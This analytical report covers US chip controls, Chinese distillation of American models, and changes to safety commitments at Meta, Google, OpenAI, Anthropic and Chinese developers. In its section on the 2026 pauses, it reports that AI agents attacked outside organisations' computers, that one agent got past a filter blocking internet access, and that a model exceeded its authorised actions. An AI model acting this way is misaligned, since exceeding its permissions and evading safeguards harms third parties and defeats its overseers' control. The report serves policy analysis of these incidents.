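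Until recently, Chinese developers could legally rent the newest chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, Moonshot was already looking for more Blackwell chips to train a much larger successor, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

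The November 2026 rule on remote access had an effect within days. Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million to use a cluster of Nvidia B300s in Indonesia, with about half up front instead of the usual 15 percent or so. It abandoned the deal the same week, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare computing capacity.

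Larger Chinese companies are shifting spending toward Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027 and may now redirect up to half of it to Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Alibaba is moving part of its budget to its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself.

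Chinese factories can't make enough chips to match this spending. SMIC can expand only slowly, and the new rules make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC and Samsung. Tencent expects to spend less on AI in 2027 than in 2026, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

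JPMorgan expects Chinese-made chips to meet about 80 percent of the country's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028, up from about 40 percent in 2025. That increase could come partly from export controls limiting how many foreign chips Chinese companies can buy. The domestic share could therefore double even if the controls slowed the growth of China's total compute.

### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

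American developers have also restricted access to their models. OpenAI blocked Chinese developers from its paid API in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, even those operating outside China. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The ban does not seem to have stopped Chinese developers from using Claude. Anthropic published figures on distillation in February and September 2026. The table combines those in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) with those in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). An exchange is one question to the model and the model's answer.

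| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |

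The September report attributed nearly 200 million exchanges to seven companies, compared with 16 million in the February report. Alibaba's use peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, according to ThePrint. The reports cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate, and Anthropic may also have become better at detecting distillation. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

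The US government supported the accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that Chinese companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. EconoTimes points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

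China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". When American officials raised the subject at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting if it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

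Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become common in industry. Beijing encourages it as a cheap way to put AI into factories, though its policies do not include instructions to copy American models. Chinese developers have also asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, which suggests that some expect the distinction to matter.

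An anonymous US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data. None of the three offered a measurement.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A carefully chosen set can therefore be useful even when it is thousands of times smaller than the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But a small set probably improves only a few skills, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all the abilities of a leading model.

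Anthropic said in October that early results showed its tighter defences had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI said its own testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning had fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If Anthropic's cut applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, still far more than the Shanghai researchers used. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round the new safeguards.

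When some US companies make their models harder to distill, Chinese developers can also turn to other companies' models. Moonshot has started to distill Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy, according to Reuters' sources cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the newest Google and Meta models are nearly as good as Claude and GPT, Moonshot may lose little by switching. Developers also cannot stop people from distilling an open-weight model, since anyone can run it privately.

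Anthropic argues that distillation hides the effect of chip controls, because people mistake skills taken from American models for proof that China can innovate around a chip shortage. It adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Both claims support Anthropic's case for tighter controls, but outsiders can test the first. If defences against distillation work, Chinese progress should slow even if new chip rules have no effect.

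### Late models at Z.ai and Moonshot

The best evidence of a slowdown so far comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, which Singapore's *Business Times* carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. It then aimed for the end of the year, but one source said the new American rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Its last three major versions came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so a twelve-month gap would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027.

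These details all come from anonymous insiders, who might exaggerate the harm to win sympathy from Chinese officials or understate it to reassure investors. The twelve-month interval is also based on a complete loss of access, whereas the Bureau will consider licences case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe, but the rule applies worldwide, so a large European cluster would need a licence too.

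The timing suggests that the two restrictions caused different delays. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay to a model that Z.ai had planned to release that month. One of Reuters' sources blamed tougher defences against distillation for part of the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such defences have a quicker effect because developers use distilled data in post-training. A loss of rented compute would do more harm to the next big pretraining runs. If Chan is right, the full effect of the November rule will not appear until the flagship models of 2027.

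Large training runs also go wrong for reasons unrelated to chip controls. OpenAI, which faces no such controls, has postponed work on its models this year, so one missed date alone is weak evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. Moonshot's warning is stronger evidence because it links the length of the delay to a specific loss of compute.

Chinese companies are finding replacements for restricted chips. Z.ai, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025, has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad than other Chinese developers do. Companies that Washington restricted earlier may therefore be better prepared for the November rule than those that could keep renting chips abroad. Switching still takes time and money, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on Ascend chips.

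Better methods could reduce the damage more than new suppliers can. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If training compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the design is equivalent to having 2.7 to 4 times as much compute. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies 3.25 months of progress per doubling of compute, so that gain would equal about five to six and a half months of progress, roughly the delay Moonshot fears.

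This calculation assumes Z.ai's claim is true, and Z.ai has a reason to reassure customers while its flagship is late. Some models of that size are also well behind the American frontier. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put the previous version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Such efficiency gains help a Chinese developer build a given model despite the restrictions, but they shorten the American lead only until American developers adopt them too.

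Moonshot has also attributed Kimi K3's gains to a new design rather than distillation. Triolo and Huang could take such results as a sign that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to use their resources more efficiently. Scarcity may have prompted individual techniques, but that would not mean the shortage helps Chinese developers overall.

### What each side should expect in 2027

Supporters' reasoning implies that the American lead will grow and remain larger. Critics can also accept that it will grow at first, because they think Chinese companies need time to switch to domestic chips. Chan, for example, expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the switch could leave China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The two sides' predictions differ more for the second half of the year.

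| What to watch | If the restrictions keep working | If Chinese developers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | Grows from about seven months to nine or more and stays there | Grows early in the year, then shrinks |
| Moonshot's next flagship | Mid-2027 or later | Earlier, with other chips replacing rented ones |
| Huawei's chips | Run models for customers but rarely train the largest | Train at least one leading model from start to finish |
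| Distillation | Stays far below its level of mid-2026 | Recovers, or moves to less protected models |

Training a leading model entirely on Chinese chips would be the clearest evidence for the critics' account. Chan calls the performance of such models "the real benchmark going forward", and Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous analyst who follows DeepSeek closely, combines the two accounts. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks China could go from about six months behind to twelve or more within a year, but with a much clearer plan for catching up.

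A change in the gap between American and Chinese models would be hard to interpret. If Chinese models fell further behind, the cause could be the restrictions or faster American progress. If the gap shrank, American companies might have been pacing themselves, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining its next model. Comparing Chinese developers with one another would help separate these causes. Moonshot depends heavily on rented Nvidia chips and Z.ai less so, but a change in the American pace would affect both. If Moonshot fell behind Z.ai in 2027, the loss of rented compute would be a likely reason.

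For Amodei's plan, the two accounts differ in how long the extra time will last. If Chinese developers adapt, American companies may have a longer lead, which makes caution easier, for only part of 2027. After that, Washington would also have less to offer Beijing in a negotiation, because Chinese developers would need American chips less.

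## Why American developers have loosened or kept their safety commitments

A longer American lead makes AI safer only if American companies use some of that time to be more careful. Between November 2024 and February 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened a safety commitment. Each mentioned competition or competitors when explaining why, but only Meta named China. In the second half of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after their own AI agents attacked other organisations' computers. Chinese competition had not eased by then, since Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July.

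### Meta opens Llama to the American military

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it can control their use only through its licence terms. The terms for Llama 3 prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama. Six researchers, some of them at the army's leading research body, had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence. Others, at the state aircraft maker AVIC, had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare. It is unclear how much either project achieved. The ChatBIT team had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little for a language model. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

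Within days, Meta's president of global affairs announced an exception for the United States. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) said that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta kept its general ban on military use, which still appears in the terms for Llama 4, released in 2025. In September 2025 Meta extended the offer to allied countries, and in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) it again linked wide use of Llama to American and allied leadership in AI.

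Clegg argued that the world would settle on one standard for open models and that it should be American. He named China as a competitor "racing to develop their own open source models". He did not mention the Reuters report. The report may have affected the timing of the decision but cannot have prompted it, because his announcement listed 14 partner companies, and Oracle, Scale AI and Lockheed Martin were already using Llama for government work.

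Pomfret and Pang's findings suggest a better argument than the one Clegg made. Because Meta could not enforce its ban, the ban restrained American contractors, who read licence terms and fear lawsuits, but had little effect on Chinese military researchers. Dropping it for American users removed their disadvantage. This argument applies only to open-weight models, since a company that keeps its weights private can deny access to both militaries.

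Meta also had a domestic reason to make an exception for the military. Officials in Washington were debating whether companies should publish the weights of capable models, and a model that helps the Pentagon is harder to restrict. Fortune (2024) placed Clegg's post in a dispute over the term "open source", which he used 13 times although the Open Source Initiative's new definition excluded Llama. Competition with China was a real concern too, because Chinese open-weight models did become Llama's main competitors. But making Llama a world standard depends mostly on ordinary developers, so the debate in Washington explains the military exception better than that aim does.

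### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 principles listed applications the company would "not design or deploy", including weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google's *Responsible AI*, a post of 4 February 2025, replaced the list with three broad tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. Google now promises to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 it had applied a similar test to technologies that might cause harm in general, but had ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. The new test is harder for outsiders to check than a flat refusal because Google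 weighs the benefits and risks in private.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his co-author James Manyika attributed the change to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. They did not name China, though it is the only undemocratic country that is a serious contender. Within two weeks, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

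Google's reason supports only half of the change. If democracies need better weapons than their rivals, Google has a reason to help democratic armies. But that need doesn't justify dropping its pledge not to build surveillance tools that break international norms, which democracies are supposed to respect.

The timing is also ambiguous. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, two weeks before Google's post, but Donald Trump took office the same day and quickly repealed President Biden's order on AI safety, which had required companies to share certain test results with the government (Fortune, 2025). Google's main American cloud competitors, Amazon and Microsoft, were already courting government customers. According to Clegg, both were hosting Llama for governments on systems built for sensitive data. Losing that business to Amazon was a more immediate danger for Google than losing it to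 Alibaba, which could not bid for Pentagon work.

Google adopted the 2018 pledge because its employees protested, and some employees still want limits. In February 2026, more than 100 of them asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to restrict how the American military uses Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

In the same post, Google also announced a stricter version of its safety framework, with new recommendations on protecting model weights and a section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. The commitment it gave up was about which customers and uses to accept, and it lost no government contracts by keeping the framework.

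### OpenAI's competitor clause

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, scored each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. OpenAI (2025) repeated that rule in a statement for the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Two months later OpenAI replaced the scores with two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. The old rule also scored risk after safeguards, so this requirement was not clearly looser.

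The clause about competitors was new. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". In the full text OpenAI undertook to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then to lower its safeguards only if three conditions held:

- it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
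- it publicly acknowledged the change
- it kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent the worst kind of spiral, but the least careful frontier developer would still determine how careful OpenAI had to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 on an invented scale and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 5. OpenAI may lower its safeguards to just above 5, but no further unless the rival or another company goes lower.

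OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this step. OpenAI would have to say publicly if it used the clause, but outsiders might never find out if its advisers accepted weaker safeguards because a rival had already raised the baseline risk.

OpenAI named no rival, but DeepSeek was an obvious example three months after R1's release, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards. However, the clause applies only when the other system has High or Critical capability. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so an American competitor was likely to reach those levels first. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety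 reviews since GPT-4, which suggests OpenAI was already hurrying its releases. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI gave a different reason for the persuasion change, arguing that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and does not fit its definition of severe harm.

The clause may become more relevant to Chinese competition. Most large American developers have their own safety frameworks, and some state laws now require them, so if a developer releases a High-capability model with few safeguards, it could well be a Chinese company publishing the model's weights.

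### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise of the four. Its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the original version as a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

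Anthropic could always revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider on the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes the promise to delay depend on competitors. The promise also covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

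| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
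| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless | Nothing in this part of the policy | No promise |

The last row follows from the others and describes the most likely situation. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's caution achieves little unless the others are cautious too. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

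Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less related to competitors. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it can run, but passing them does not prove that a model is dangerous, and a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results. Some of the protections it had envisioned for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites a RAND report's conclusion that security good enough to stop the most capable spy agencies is "currently not possible". A company that had promised to pause until it reached that standard might have had to pause indefinitely.

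The main text of Anthropic's new policy never mentions China. The closest it comes is the fear of foreign spies, and it refers only to "competitors". Without its American rivals, Anthropic would be about seven months ahead of the best Chinese models, and might well consider that a significant lead. But OpenAI and Google are close behind it, so American competition explains the loosened promise better than Chinese competition does. Chinese companies could still matter in the second situation, where the promise applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures. A single Chinese developer with such a model and weak safety measures would release Anthropic from the promise.

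Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, let outside experts review it. If it relies mainly on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board, must both approve. It also promised to keep the protections against biological and chemical weapons introduced in 2025, whatever its competitors do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

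### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In the same week, the government was pressing Anthropic to drop other commitments. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also built these limits into the models. The department demanded that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for "any lawful purpose" and threatened to cancel the contract.

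In his public reply of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed in using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries" and listed Anthropic's record of military work, including being the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he said he could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand, according to Fortune (2026). He argued that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the department's revised wording had made almost no progress on either limit.

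President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it can use to exclude a supplier on security grounds. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told CBS News that the country must defend itself against "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia". He cited the rivalry to explain why Anthropic served the military at all, but denied that it justified removing every limit. As with Google, the rivalry supports one of the two disputed uses much better than the other. A general might say that American forces need autonomous weapons because China will have them, but that reasoning doesn't extend to spying on Americans, which does nothing to match China.

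Competition among American companies quickly weakened Anthropic's refusal. Axios reported that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic also benefited, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute.

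The courts have disagreed about the designation. In the summer a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges found that the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed.

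That ruling makes such commitments riskier for developers. A company that builds a limit into its model, however good its reasons, may lose its defence work, and its customers may have to stop using the model in their own defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took their most costly precautions of 2026 after incidents, and their published commitments don't fully explain these precautions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).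 On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. Only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full hacking abilities, because Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

In another incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the open internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause covered work in which a model can act on other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when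 it was confident in additional safeguards.

Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Anthropic's precautions followed a similar discovery. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cyber tests by outsiders and suspended for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings, such as computer networks, in which models practise. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he implied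 that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These companies had several reasons to stop that were unrelated to their published promises. An agent that attacks strangers' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of the month that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Hawley's investigation came too late to explain the August pause, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen something like it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because business customers will not trust an agent that exceeds its instructions. Safety and sales usually conflict when a precaution delays a product that works, but this agent did not work properly.

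In race models, everyone shares the benefit of one company's caution, but in this case the developer itself would bear much of the harm from releasing a faulty agent. Competition from domestic rivals didn't stop OpenAI from pausing either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, within days of OpenAI's wider pause.

The pauses are therefore good evidence that American companies can stop for a few weeks without losing their lead over China. A two-week pause uses up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, even if it doesn't slow Chinese developers at all. The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would stop before an incident, when the danger exists only in forecasts. After an incident, executives have proof of the danger to show investors and employees, which they lack if they pause because of an ambiguous test result. Anthropic cited this difficulty when it changed its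 policy.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

Companies also accepted new outside checks that autumn. Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

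On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

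The administration accepted these measures without giving up its view that the United States must stay ahead. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord calls for auditors and committees, which cost money and staff time, but it sets no limit on the pace of development. It could also help the companies argue that further regulation is unnecessary, although OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier.

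The accord is also weaker than a law because companies that sign it can leave without a penalty, and their own safety frameworks have shown how quickly voluntary terms change. Its main value may be that it gives journalists, employees and a future Congress a written standard to hold the companies to.

### Whether Chinese or American competition explains the changes

| Change | Rival the company named | Nearer pressure |
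|---|---|---|
| Meta opens Llama to the US military | China | The debate in Washington over open weights |
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge | None, though it said democracies should lead | Competition for US government contracts, and a new administration |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause | None | Any careless developer, most likely an American one at first |
| Anthropic makes its promise to pause conditional | "Competitors" | American companies a few months behind, unclear tests and no federal rules |

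China directly influenced Meta, whose models compete with Chinese open-weight models and whose ban on military use the Chinese army had ignored. Google alluded to China in its explanation, but the business it stood to win or lose was American. In the other two cases, the closest competitors were American.

The rivalry also affected developers indirectly, through federal policy. Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety had been slow and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Officials who oppose a mandatory slowdown often cite China. Without federal rules, a developer has no assurance that its American competitors will take the same precautions, so it is less willing to commit alone. Officials' fear of China can therefore weaken a company's promises even if the company worries mainly about OpenAI or Google. If that is right, a law binding all American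 developers would remove much of the pressure, even without an agreement with Beijing.

The dates do not show that American developers were simply responding to Chinese progress. Google changed its principles soon after the release of R1, but also soon after the change of president. Meta had made its change before R1. When Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's best model on a coding leaderboard in July 2026, the companies interrupted training rather than loosening their commitments further, although that month's incidents might have forced the interruption anyway.

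Public documents can't show how much executives thought about China when they made these decisions. Companies write these documents partly for officials in Washington who worry about China. Naming China can win their support, while complaining about Google or OpenAI sounds like ordinary commercial rivalry. Silence about China is equally hard to interpret, because a company that sells to Chinese-owned businesses or hopes to return to China has a reason not to mention it. The published policies also don't show whether OpenAI's advisers have ever accepted weaker safeguards because of a rival's model, or what officials told the companies in private. Records from the Pentagon lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation might eventually answer some of these questions. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer others by publicly naming the competitor and model that prompted them each time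 they relax a safeguard.

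## What Chinese developers have committed to and why

Chinese developers have made public safety commitments since 2024, and Chinese law gives them some duties that American developers don't have, though opponents of an American slowdown often assume that Chinese developers would take few precautions of their own. Few of the commitments, however, would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and the laws mostly deal with what AI services show the public.

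### The voluntary commitments

In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The 16 signatories promised to set levels of risk they would not accept, plan what they would do if a model exceeded one, and publish these plans by the next summit, in February 2025. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai still had no published safety framework. The commitments include no penalty for failing to publish one.

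In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a similar set of promises, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limitations. The alliance is an industry body that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs the alliance's secretariat.

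Singer found that some of the wording was identical to the Seoul text. The Chinese version has more on data security and calls for appropriate precautions when a company publishes model weights. Its signatories promised to look for dangers, but the text sets no red lines specifying which ones would make them stop. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

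In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international work on AI safety, released an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Its seven commitments add cooperation with other countries and the prevention of misuse in "frontier fields". Each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines. The signatories invite public oversight, but the framework includes no named auditor or penalty, although CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

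Chinese researchers have been more specific about thresholds. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. Developers can routinely release models that stay below the yellow lines. If a model crosses a yellow line, they must add safeguards and control access, and if it crosses a red line, they should suspend development or release. The framework is a template and applies only to companies that choose to adopt it.

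### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

DeepSeek made the most detailed commitment of any Chinese developer on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy draws on the second version of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and assigns it to a tier:

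- **L1**, weaker than the strongest open-weight model: DeepSeek may publish the weights after its standard safety checks.
- **L2**, at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model but behind the leading closed ones: DeepSeek must also compare the remaining risk with its red lines, reduce it, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3**, as capable as the leading closed models or better: DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports.

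DeepSeek approves online services and open-weight releases separately, so it can offer a model through its website while withholding the weights. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters don't come with the download.

DeepSeek makes all the decisions internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts only when necessary, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company has set no numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Liu doubts that companies will follow such policies strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

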